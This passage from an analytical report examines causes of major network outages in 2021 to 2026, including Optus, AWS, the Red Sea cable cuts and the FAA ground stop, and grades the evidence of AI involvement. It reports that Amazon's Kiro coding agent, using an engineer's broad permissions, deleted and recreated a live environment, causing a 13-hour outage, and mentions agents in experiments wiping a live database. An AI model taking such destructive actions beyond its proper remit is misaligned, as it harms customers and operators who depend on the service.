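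When an emergency call fails on a phone's own network, the phone is supposed to switch to any other available network. But Optus had cut how long a phone kept trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10, after one model of phone had trouble retrying failed emergency calls. The shorter limit appears to have made switching less reliable. Some phones then looked for a 3G network, though Australian operators had shut theirs down, and reached another company's network only after 40 to 60 seconds, if at all. The shorter limit and the 3G shutdown had each been a reasonable decision on its own.

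The repair was easy. At 2:20 in the afternoon, Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and emergency calls worked again within minutes. Almost all of the 14-hour delay came before anyone at Optus understood that there was a problem:

- Two alarms went off soon after the work began. Nokia dismissed the first as a result of the upgrade. After the second, Optus asked whether the upgrade was the cause but didn't investigate further.
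- Engineers who checked the network after the work missed a rise in failed calls.
- Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total. If the affected area makes a tenth of the country's emergency calls and three-quarters of those fail, the national failure rate rises by just 7.5 percentage points.
- From 10:13, five customers called Optus to report that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script about immediate danger and passed none of the reports on.
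- At 1:31, the South Australian ambulance service told Optus, which finally made test calls.

Nokia's engineers could reach the gateway, so the outage does not support the claim that engineers repair faults slowly because they lose access. Communications failed instead because many of the people who knew about the fault were in the middle of an emergency, and the few who reported it reached staff who had no instructions for passing on such reports. A better backup link to the equipment would not have helped, but monitoring calls state by state might have saved most of the 14 hours.

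In July 2026, the Australian communications regulator took Optus to court, alleging that the company breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each contravention, so the total could in theory reach about A$251 million. Optus companies had already paid over A$12 million for failures connected with an earlier outage in November 2023.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

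The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 began without anybody making a change. The fault was in northern Virginia, in a program that updates DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. One part of the program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Amazon ran three identical copies of a second part, the Enactor, to put the plans into effect, so that the work could continue if one failed.

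AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two Enactors clashed:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, so nothing stopped it.
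4. The second Enactor deleted old plans as part of its normal clean-up, including the one that the first had just applied.

The address record for DynamoDB was now empty, and the system was in a state that no Enactor could repair. Each Enactor had followed its instructions correctly. Running several of them protected Amazon against one kind of failure, but it made this one possible because they could all write to the same record.

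New connections to DynamoDB began to fail at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. The problem also affected some of their internal tools, and they took until 1:15 AM to repair the most important ones so that recovery could continue. They had restored the DNS record by 2:25 AM, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failures began.

Most of the outage came after DynamoDB recovered. Amazon manages its physical servers through short leases, which a control system that depends on DynamoDB has to renew every few minutes. Many leases expired while the database was down. When it came back, the control system tried to renew so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, and engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited new work and restarted some of the machines, and by 5:28 they had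 restored the leases.

Next, a backlog of network settings caused new servers to start without a working connection. Automatic health checks wrongly registered this as a fault in the equipment that distributes traffic, and removed healthy machines from service. Engineers switched off this response at 9:36 a.m. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., after about 14 and a half hours, though Amazon didn't finish repairing one of its data services until the following morning.

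The outage lasted about five and a half times as long as the DNS fault that started it. Most of the extra time came from systems that depended on DynamoDB and couldn't recover by themselves when it returned. Little came from engineers losing their tools, since they had the key ones back in less than an hour and a half.

Servers that were already running kept working, which limited the damage. But the outage also affected some customers outside Virginia, because they signed in through systems there. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, put the disruption at over 15 hours and listed Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on Amazon's software heard busy tones or silence.

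Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site moved to another region, as Amazon had planned, but it relied on another system for account details, and that system was returning wrong answers that locked out legitimate users. The site was designed to ignore that system only if it returned errors. Backups against faulty AI would also need to handle wrong answers, because an AI system that makes a mistake usually still returns an answer.

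### The Red Sea cable cuts

On 6 September 2025, several submarine cables failed in the Red Sea near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, including two of the main systems that link Europe with the Middle East and South Asia. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thought a commercial ship had probably caused the damage, most likely by dragging its anchor. Users in India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates had slow or unreliable connections. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud service to expect delays on traffic that normally passed through the Middle East, but the traffic kept flowing, and within about a day the company no longer detected problems.

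The cuts were a common-cause failure, since several cables lay in the same narrow stretch of sea. Rerouting limited the harm. When a cable breaks, the equipment at each end detects the loss of signal almost immediately. Routers stop advertising the paths that used the cable, and neighbouring routers switch to the next-best paths. Operators can then move more traffic by hand, or rent capacity on other cables, as Pakistan's main telecoms company did.

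A detour slows connections but doesn't necessarily break them. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, so a detour that adds 10,000 kilometres each way between Mumbai and Frankfurt would delay a message and its reply by about 100 milliseconds. A person on a video call might notice this, but an email or a bank transfer would arrive as usual.

Rerouting works only if the remaining cables have enough spare capacity. Suppose four cables each run at 60 per cent of capacity. If one fails, the other three can carry all the traffic at 80 per cent. If two fail, the remaining two would have to run at 120 per cent, so users would lose data or wait. The Red Sea outage stayed limited because operators had enough spare capacity on other routes and nothing had damaged the control plane that chooses between them.

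### What the bad cases had in common

| Case | Shared dependency | Speed of spread | Engineers' access | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warning system, 1961 | One relay station | Immediate | Normal lines lost, but a bomber could reach a radar site | Unclear |
| Facebook, 2021 | Backbone and DNS | Very fast | Normal and out-of-band access both lost | About 6 hours |
| Rogers, 2022 | Core network | 15 minutes | Management network lost, with no backup link | About 26 hours |
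| Optus, 2025 | One gateway | Immediate for emergency calls | No loss reported | About 14 hours, but only minutes once Optus gave the order |
| AWS, 2025 | One DNS record | Immediate, then further failures over several hours | Some internal tools lost | 2.6 hours for the record, 14.5 for the whole event |
| Red Sea, 2025 | One stretch of seabed | Immediate | Kept | About a day for most of the disruption to Azure; cable repairs usually take weeks |

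Every outage in the table involved a shared dependency, including the contained one, so that alone can't explain why some were so much worse. The speed of failure can't explain it either, since the cables failed as abruptly as anything else in the table.

A more recent Australian outage also suggests that a fault that starts slowly can still become large. In July 2026, engineers at Telstra, the country's largest phone company, restarted a server that supplies the time to other equipment, and it came back with a date in 2006. The wrong date gradually spread and invalidated the digital certificates that phones and network equipment use to identify one another. Telstra's chief executive told senators that the impact was limited at first and grew as people woke up and used their phones (*Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*). According to TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of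 the Week*, Telstra detected the first problems at 4:20 and isolated the server at 7:11. Those almost three hours of warning were of limited use until engineers knew what was spreading. At its peak, the fault affected about 45 per cent of calls and data sessions, according to the same article.

The worst outages differed most clearly from the others in how the equipment failed. Routers stop using a cut cable because it has clearly failed. In the worst outages, equipment often looked healthy when it wasn't, or looked faulty when it was working, and the automatic backups made the wrong choice. Rogers' masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't carry their calls. Facebook's working DNS servers took themselves out of service because they had lost contact with other parts of the network. Amazon's health checks removed working machines. Optus' network still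 carried ordinary calls, so many phones didn't find a rival network in time to make an emergency call.

Backups need to be tested with equipment that has only partly failed. Rogers has signed an agreement with other operators that lets its customers make emergency calls on their networks during a major outage. Xona Partners recommended testing this arrangement with Rogers' masts running and its core network down, because phones had failed to make emergency calls under those conditions in 2022.

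At Facebook and Rogers, the people and tools needed for the repair also depended on the failed network. The owners of the Red Sea cables lost some links but could still call a repair ship, and Microsoft could reroute traffic without waiting for the cables to be repaired. Customers mostly stayed online in the meantime, so the repair could take weeks without causing an outage of that length.

### Out-of-band access

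The obvious safeguard is out-of-band access. In its simplest form, an engineer uses another company's mobile network to connect to a small device beside the router, then types commands as if sitting at the router. If the bad setting is the only fault, the engineer can correct it in minutes without travelling to the site.

Facebook had a separate backup route for engineers to reach its equipment, but lost that too. Even a route with its own cable, power supply and supplier can fail if engineers need the main network to log in, look up the device's address or open the instructions. For example, the equipment at both ends may be separate from the main network but still rely on the same password server.

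Based on Rogers' experience, Xona Partners recommended that operators separate the management network from the one that carries customers' traffic, both physically and in software, and buy backup links from another company for important sites. It also suggested satellite links for remote sites and second SIM cards for critical staff. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams backup phones. The CRTC, the Canadian regulator, concluded in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that the company's measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

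Such a route is more useful when more sites need repair. During Optus' earlier outage, in November 2023, the company had to reboot around 100 devices at 14 locations by hand, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. If one team needed an hour to travel to each location and an hour to work there, it would take 28 hours. Fourteen teams could finish in two hours, but only if the company could call them all out, which is harder when its own phones aren't working.

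Out-of-band access also creates a security risk, because intruders could use it too. During Facebook's outage, protections that were sensible in normal conditions slowed its engineers down. A company can reduce this conflict between security and access by giving the backup route its own passwords, kept somewhere staff can reach without the network, and by recording everything anyone does over it. It should probably also prevent AI agents from changing the backup route's settings, because otherwise an agent could close both the main route and the backup with one mistake.

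Some repairs don't require engineers to reach the equipment. Many routers can automatically undo a change if an engineer doesn't confirm it within a few minutes. Rogers hadn't turned this feature on, and Xona Partners thought it unclear whether it would have helped. The core began to fail two minutes after the deletion, and if staff had already confirmed the change, the routers would have kept the bad setting. A longer wait before confirming gives slow faults time to appear, but makes every routine change take longer.

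A realistic drill is the only reliable way to find a hidden dependency. Xona Partners took Rogers' lack of backup access as a sign that the company hadn't thoroughly practised its disaster plan. Facebook had practised a great deal, but not for the loss of its backbone, perhaps because that seemed too unlikely or too disruptive to simulate. An operator could start by disconnecting one site when traffic is low to see whether the engineers can still log in.

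### How much a few famous outages can prove

People remember these outages because they were long, widespread or frightening, so they are a poor sample of network faults. Suppose a country's networks have 1,000 faults, and engineers are cut off in 100 of them. Twenty of those 100 last more than six hours, and so do 20 of the other 900. If journalists and regulators investigate only the 40 long outages, they will find that engineers lost access in half of them. Because engineers lost access in only one in ten of all faults, this suggests that losing access is linked to longer repairs. If they had lost access in half of all faults, the same finding would suggest that it made no difference to the length of the repair. Operators rarely publish the figures needed to distinguish these two cases.

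The timelines are better evidence than the number of cases because they don't depend on how the cases were chosen. Rogers' staff spent hours waiting for logs they couldn't reach and SIM cards that colleagues were driving to them. The timelines show that lost communications can lengthen a repair by hours, but not how often this happens.

The Red Sea case is also an imperfect comparison, because a broken cable differs from a bad router setting in many ways besides the outcome. A better comparison for Rogers would be a company that deleted a similar filter but had limited the number of routes its core network would accept. Its engineers would have seen an alarm and restored the filter, so no regulator would have commissioned a report on the incident.

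Inquiries can also be biased. Facebook and AWS wrote their own accounts, and Xona Partners relied mainly on Rogers' answers to its questions. Facebook, AWS and Rogers all had reasons to present their failures as unusual and already fixed. Outside investigators, on the other hand, can blame individuals for missing what only became obvious later.

The Schott review of the Triple Zero outage at Optus listed ten mistakes and attributed them to "a lack of care about a critical service" and to staff not following procedures. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's response to the review, argues that the engineers carried out the chosen procedure exactly as written, after three colleagues had reviewed it. The procedure was the wrong one, and the review didn't find out why they had chosen it. It also didn't examine why three reviewers missed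 the same omission, or how often similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. One engineer had isolated the firewall as an extra precaution, which suggests that the engineer cared about the service.

If carelessness caused the outage, Optus needs stricter supervision. But if the cause was confusing procedures and frequent false alarms, even a careful engineer could repeat the mistake under stricter supervision. Similarly, if an AI agent's bad command starts an outage, investigators who look no further than the command may never find out why the network accepted it or why the engineers needed a day to undo it.

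## Outages of 2025 and 2026 linked to AI

After an AI agent took down part of Amazon's cloud in December 2025, Amazon and the press disagreed about whether to blame the agent or the access the company had given it. AI's role in a series of US outages in November 2026 is much harder to establish. The one outage among them that disrupted a national communication network apparently had nothing to do with AI.

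### The Kiro incident

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, meaning the software and settings in which a service runs. One AWS service in mainland China was down for 13 hours.

Engineers often delete and recreate a test environment because this quickly clears an obscure fault and affects no customers. Doing the same to a live system causes an outage. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake when they ran routine tests that wiped a live database.

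Amazon replied that the cause was user error in access control, not AI. An engineer had wider permissions than intended, and Amazon argued that any software tool, or an engineer typing by hand, could have done the same damage with them. The company also stressed that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in one of its 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working.

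Amazon's engineers normally needed a colleague to approve a change like this one, but Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions, which were broad enough to skip that step. A colleague reviewing a request to delete the environment would probably have asked which environment it meant. By default, Kiro also asks its user for confirmation before acting, but the user can turn this off. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

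Amazon explains how to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. Suppose 200 engineers had the same excess permissions for a year and none of them deleted a live environment, while an agent did so within a month. The permissions would have made the outage possible, but the agent would have made it much more likely. Amazon would need to publish figures on how often engineers and agents with the same permissions delete live environments to show that the agent's involvement was a coincidence.

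The incident is good evidence that an AI agent can cause an outage, but it provides little evidence about whether fragile communication networks amplify such failures. The failure stayed in one service, and there is no sign in either account that engineers lost contact with the equipment.

A similar accident on a telephone network would be more informative, because engineers might need that same network to repair it. No phone company appears to have reported one. That may be because phone companies give their AI agents few permissions, or because they record such accidents as human error. Amazon classified the Kiro outage as user error, and outsiders would probably never have linked it to AI without the newspaper's sources.

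### The outages of November 2026

Several large American organisations had outages within about a week:

- In the week of 9 November, Microsoft customers lost access to Outlook email and other Microsoft 365 services.
- On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide.
- On Monday 16 November, some JPMorgan Chase customers struggled to use their accounts. Later that day, United Airlines briefly delayed its departing flights.
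- In the same week, Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages, and so did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

Many people online blamed AI agents. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing.

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported Microsoft's more ordinary explanation, that a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity together overwhelmed servers as they were recovering. Conditions like these can be harmless separately. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. It can cope if traffic grows by a fifth, to 840, or if capacity falls by a fifth, to 800. If both happen together, it receives 40 more requests a second than it can handle, and retries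 can then keep it overloaded.

AI could still have contributed if it helped write the bug or if AI agents sent some of the extra traffic, but no public evidence supports either possibility. Konkel (2026) reports in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* that officials also saw no link between Microsoft's outage and the FAA's.

### The ground stop of 13 November

The FAA's telecommunications network carries controllers' voices to radio antennas around the country and brings back pilots' replies and radar data. L3Harris, a defence contractor, has run it since 2002. Much of the network uses time-division multiplexing (TDM), an old method that gives each connection a fixed, recurring time slot on a shared line. Copper phone lines are becoming impossible to maintain, so L3Harris is moving sites to fibre and installing devices that translate between the old equipment and modern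 networks.

One of these sites was a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the phone company had required the change. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, explained to Congress on 1 December what went wrong there, as MPR News reported in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). With the times and traffic figures in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, the sequence was:

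1. On 21 October, technicians tried to install a new router at El Dorado and failed.
2. On 13 November, they tried again. The router still had trouble joining the network because of a flaw in the fibre line, but a technician "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words.
3. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line. The network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
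4. The flood overloaded older equipment. Controllers reported intermittent radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights, at times on both their primary and backup lines. The trouble also reached several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports.
5. At about 3:30 in the afternoon, Eastern time, the FAA stopped departures nationwide.
6. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed a few weeks earlier was also misbehaving. The network stabilised, and flights resumed at 8:15.

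The flood was only 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. An ordinary web server can handle more than that, but the comparison is rough because the FAA hasn't published how much traffic its old equipment could handle. The routers were also broadcasting (sending messages to many devices at once). If each of 250 attempts a second reached 100 devices, the network would have to handle 25,000 messages a second. The FAA later switched off broadcasting on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones.

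This is a clear example of fragility, since work at one remote radio site disrupted more than three-quarters of the country's high-altitude control centres. The backup lines gave little protection because the flood reached them too. Some early accounts reported an even wider failure. AiSeek's news summary *FAA nationwide ground stop disrupts thousands of flights after communications failure* (2026) attributed the figure of 22 affected centres to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy. The FAA's later statement gives 17 out of 22, so the higher figure is probably the total number of centres rather than the number affected.

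About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could talk to and track aircraft. Stopping departures kept controllers from having to handle more aircraft over unreliable links. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a page of questions and answers, describes the decision as a precaution.

The ground stop avoided the danger but caused delays that outlasted the fault. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA cautions that the stop didn't directly cause all of these cancellations. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. Departures stopped for less than five hours, but passengers faced days of disruption,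 presumably because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places when flights resumed.

### Disagreement about the cause

Everyone involved agrees that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about why it started and who should have stopped it.

L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre, and asked the manufacturer of one of them, which it didn't name, for a software change. The FAA had identified the new devices as products of Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported HPE's answer that its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that HPE wasn't the company asked for new software. HPE's chief executive said the device was a simple bridge between old and modern circuits, not a router. Cisco, which made the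 older routers that the FAA is replacing, didn't respond to Burke's questions.

Bedford blamed a bad installation, a bad configuration, and a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment. Duffy put more weight on slow detection, saying L3Harris could have shortened the ground stop by finding and isolating the router sooner (Funk, *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*, 2026).

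These accounts are mostly compatible. A poor installation on a flawed line could have made two types of equipment react badly to each other, and the old network could then have spread the resulting flood while its operators looked for the source. Each party's emphasis also fits its interests. L3Harris pointed to a product that needs new software, and HPE pointed to the installer. The FAA blamed the old network, not its modernisation programme, while Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment. The network's age probably does explain much of the spread, but work to replace that network set off the flood.

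Bedford's three elements resemble what Perrow called a normal accident, in which small failures interact unexpectedly. L3Harris had installed 68 similar Juniper devices without trouble, so the device alone wasn't enough to cause a flood. But Perrow would probably have objected to the label because a technician forced the installation through after an earlier attempt had failed. He didn't count Chernobyl as a normal accident because of the same sort of avoidable mistake.

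The FAA also underestimated the risk of the work. Silverman (2026), in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*, reported that the agency usually works on major facilities at night but allowed daytime work at remote sites because it considered the risk low. Duffy pointed out that similar work had gone well thousands of times, but a low risk per job can still add up to a substantial risk across the whole programme. The FAA has finished about 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre and has 1,500 left. If one conversion in 3,700 causes a national stop, the remaining 1,500 have about a one in three chance of causing at least one more. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single event, and it does not account for the precautions the FAA has since taken.

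The FAA also had earlier warnings. In 2009, a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, misconfigured a router during similar work, which delayed 820 flights. In September 2025, both of Dallas's main airports stopped flights for about five hours after data links failed. According to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA found that L3Harris hadn't made sure the backups worked.

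Nobody has found that AI had any part in the November ground stop. A human technician did the installation, and the work wasn't a security fix. The evidence that AI wasn't involved is stronger here than in the other November cases, because L3Harris and HPE each had good reason to say so if the other had used an AI tool badly.

The ground stop is still relevant to AI, because the same flood would presumably have followed if an AI agent had forced the setting through. A limit on connection attempts would help in either case. Suppose a remote site normally makes ten connection attempts a minute, and the network blocks any site that makes more than 100 in a minute. A site making 200 attempts a second would be blocked after half a second. The limit would have to allow for restarts after a power cut, when many healthy devices reconnect at once.

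The case is weaker evidence that broken communications slow repairs. The source was probably harder to trace because the symptoms appeared across the country, far from the two sites producing them. But no published account mentions engineers losing their own access, and L3Harris hasn't said how long the tracing took. Hanson (2026) notes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the company also didn't explain why the flood spread so widely.

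### Rushed security fixes

AI may have contributed to some of the other outages without touching the systems that failed. The explanation has four steps:

1. AI models find security flaws in software much faster than people can.
2. Attackers could use similar models to find and exploit the same flaws, so organisations hurry to fix them.
3. Staff install more fixes (patches) and have less time to test each one.
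4. Some patches break the systems they are meant to protect.

The most direct evidence comes from the office of Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. A spokesperson linked badly installed patches of this kind to both the NSA outage and the banking outages, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Another news outlet, the Washington Sun, reported that the NSA and the heads of banks had told Congress the same thing.

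Warner's position makes this more credible than an outsider's guess, but the claim is second-hand. The two reports may also describe the same conversations, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. Neither the banks nor the NSA has published a technical account that would let engineers check the claim.

Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. A bad patch can introduce a bug, so Chase's account is consistent with the explanation from Warner's office. It doesn't confirm that explanation, because banks had software bugs long before AI began finding security flaws.

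The pressure to patch software is better documented than the outages that rushed patches may have caused. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos, an AI model that is unusually good at finding them. They joined 3,000 of the bank's own staff. This is good evidence that AI has changed the workload, but it doesn't show that a rushed fix caused the bank's outage in November.

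Several security executives find the explanation plausible. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the recent outages to a "deluge of patches". Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Both men know the work well, but there is no sign that either had seen the records of the organisations whose systems failed.

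Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, and Steinhauer also disagree about whether anybody made a mistake. Shah called the outages a failure of implementation, because the AI may lack information about what else a fix will break and the person approving it sees only a recommendation. Steinhauer saw them as disruption caused by necessary repairs, like closing a bridge to mend a crack before the bridge collapses. Steinhauer expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as organisations work through them.

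Steinhauer's view is reasonable if outages from bad patches are short and attacks do much more damage. Suppose an untested patch has a one per cent chance of causing a three-hour outage. A week of testing reduces that chance to 0.1 per cent but leaves a 0.5 per cent chance that attackers use the flaw first and stop the service for 100 hours. Patching at once leads to an average of 0.03 hours of lost service, and waiting leads to about 0.5 hours. The bank should therefore patch at once, even though it will have ten times as many outages from bad patches.

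A fragile network can make it better to test a patch for a week than to install it at once. If a bad patch also cuts off the engineers, or the failure spreads to other services, the outage might last 60 hours instead of three. With these numbers, installing at once would lose an average of 0.6 hours, slightly more than the 0.56 hours lost by waiting. Organisations can often avoid the choice by installing a patch on a few machines first, provided the fault shows up there before they install it everywhere.

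Patching can also create a common-cause failure. If an AI model finds a flaw in software that many banks use, those banks may all install the same faulty fix within days. No published evidence shows that the banks and the NSA had installed the same patch.

### The case for coincidence

Some engineers think people saw a pattern in unrelated events. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, a company that makes software for monitoring computer systems, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. Fong-Jones called them cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and saw no connection with using AI to write or release code. The security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly said that people tend to treat coincidences as conspiracies. Although users reported more problems that week than in any other week of the past year, the month as a whole had fewer major outages than usual.

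The stated causes support this view for Microsoft and the FAA, but less so for the banks and the NSA, where a rushed patch could have triggered a cascading failure. Fong-Jones may be right about how the trouble spread, and Warner's office about how some of it began.

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on AI. He argued that organisations are running more complex systems faster and more cheaply while cutting cross-checks, stress tests and other safeguards. AI could add to this pressure, but so could smaller budgets or managers who want faster results. If Woods is right, the same systems would have become more fragile without AI, although perhaps more slowly.

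Investigators could settle much of the argument with records of the changes made in the hours before each outage. They would need to know what changed, whether the change fixed a security flaw, whether AI had found the flaw, whether staff had shortened the usual tests, and who or what wrote the patch. Reports of "AI-driven patches" could mean patches for flaws that AI found or patches that AI wrote. More time for testing would help with both, but only patches written by AI give a bank a reason to restrict AI coding tools.

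### Grading the incidents

The evidence of AI involvement falls into four grades. "AI acted" means an AI system took the action that caused the outage. "AI changed the workload" means people or ordinary software took that action under pressure that AI had created. "AI suspected" means somebody has proposed a role for AI without specific evidence, and no detailed explanation has ruled it out. "No AI role found" means the outage has a specific explanation that doesn't involve AI.

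| Outage | AI involvement | Strength of the evidence | Did fragile communications amplify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in China, December 2025 | AI acted | Strong that Kiro made the change; disputed whether AI was to blame | No sign of it |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | No AI role found | Moderate, based on the company's explanation | Probably, because overload hindered the recovery of an email service |
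| FAA, November 2026 | No AI role found | Fairly strong, since rival companies agree on the flood and none blames AI | Yes, in reach; unclear in duration |
| Banks, November 2026 | AI changed the workload | Weak to moderate for the group, weak for any one bank | No evidence |
| United Airlines, November 2026 | AI suspected | Very weak; United cited only a technology problem | Unknown |
| NSA, November 2026 | AI changed the workload | Weak to moderate, and second-hand | Unknown; a communications system failed, but its effects aren't public |

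Only one of these outages clearly involved an action by an AI agent, Amazon's Kiro, and it affected the fewest people. The clearest case of amplification involved no AI. The size of the Amazon outage depended on what Kiro had permission to delete, so this one accident doesn't show that AI's failures stay small. An agent with the same freedom on the FAA's network could have done far more damage.

Some of these grades could change. Microsoft's bug was months old, and a review of how it entered the software might show that an AI tool wrote it. A bank might find that its bad change had nothing to do with security. The grade for the FAA is the least likely to change, although L3Harris and HPE may keep disputing which device was at fault.

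## Outage statistics and the record of AI in network operations

Determining whether AI is making outages more common requires a count of all outages over several years, including those nobody has linked to AI, rather than a handful of known incidents. Regulators and industry bodies keep such counts, but each count covers a different set of failures, and a change in what it covers can easily be mistaken for a change in how reliable networks are.

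### Europe's register

EU telecom operators report significant incidents to their national regulators, which send a yearly summary to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA measures harm in user-hours, or person-hours of lost service.

| Year | Incidents | User-hours lost (millions) | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 168 | 5,106 | 30 |
| 2022 | 155 | 11,209 | 72 |
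| 2023 | 156 | 3,906 | 25 |
| 2024 | 188 | 1,743 | 9 |

The incident count for 2021 comes from *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021* (Paganini, 2022), and the other figures for 2021 and 2022 come from ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2022* (2024). *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) gives the later figures and concludes that networks are probably becoming more resilient, because the number of incidents rose while the harm fell. The total service time lost in 2024 equals almost four hours per EU resident.

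The trend in user-hours lost depends heavily on the starting year. The total fell by 84 per cent between 2022 and 2024, but in 2024 it was still more than two-thirds higher than in 2019, when it was about 1,030 million according to ENISA's online dashboard. The rise in the number of incidents is also hard to interpret, because most countries have recently lowered their reporting thresholds and smaller failures now count.

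Faulty software changes and updates account for the whole improvement between 2023 and 2024. They caused the loss of 2,731 million user-hours in 2023 and 524 million in 2024, a drop of 2,207 million. The total for all causes fell by slightly less, so losses from other causes rose slightly. Roughly two dozen faulty changes produced the 2023 figure, and a few very bad ones could account for most of it. An AI agent's mistaken command would probably belong in this category, but the category's losses vary too much from year to year to reveal AI's effects.

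| Root cause, 2024 | Incidents | Share of incidents | User-hours lost (millions) | Share of user-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% |

The share of incidents attributed to human error has stayed close to a fifth since 2012. This doesn't show that AI has had no effect on mistakes, because regulators put similar mistakes in different categories. Of the 29 faulty software changes in 2024, they classed 13 as human errors and most or all of the rest as system failures. They could class a faulty change by an AI agent as either.

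The register also leaves out most small failures. Romania's regulator, ANCOM, counted 861 incidents there in 2024, more than four times ENISA's total for the whole EU. Power supply problems caused over 55 per cent of the Romanian incidents. ENISA's figures therefore understate how often networks fail for ordinary local reasons.

### When the rules change

In October 2024 a new EU law began to replace the telecom reporting rules, and the figures since then are very hard to compare with earlier ones. On ENISA's dashboard, the user-hours lost in digital infrastructure, which includes telecoms, fell 95 per cent, from 2,362 million in 2024 to 127 million in 2025. A real fall of that size would be very surprising, especially in the year of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Even if the whole 2025 total came from those two countries, it would amount to only about two hours per resident. For the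 quarter of the blackout, the dashboard shows 2.2 million user-hours lost in digital infrastructure and about 21 million across all sectors, so it almost certainly leaves out most of the disruption.

The dashboard also contains more obvious errors. It lists 34 minor incidents in 2019 with a combined duration of 8.3 million hours, or about 28 years each. For the second quarter of 2026, it lists 543 incidents and no affected users, presumably because nobody had entered the user numbers when the data was published.

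CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post from Austria's computer emergency team, criticises ENISA for publishing such data without explanation. For years, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions, but the 2025 data show 941 malicious actions and 447 system failures across all sectors. Attacks may have increased, but countries also adopted the new law at different times, and in Austria attacks make up a much larger share of voluntary reports than of mandatory ones. A small country that encourages voluntary reports could outweigh several large ones. CERT.at considers the data unfit for making decisions, which seems fair for anything after 2024. The older telecom series is better, though it still mixes countries with different thresholds.

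In May 2026 EU governments agreed on a uniform format for incident reports, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). The format should eventually make countries easier to compare, but it will also create another break in the time series.

### Britain and the United States

British figures changed just as sharply. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, received 1,209 reports of non-malicious failures in the year to August 2023 and 1,523 in the year to August 2024, according to techUK's *Ofcom releases Connected Nations 2024 with positive signs of progress*. Ofcom (2026) then reported that the number fell from 1,518 in the year to September 2024 to 616 in the year to September 2025.

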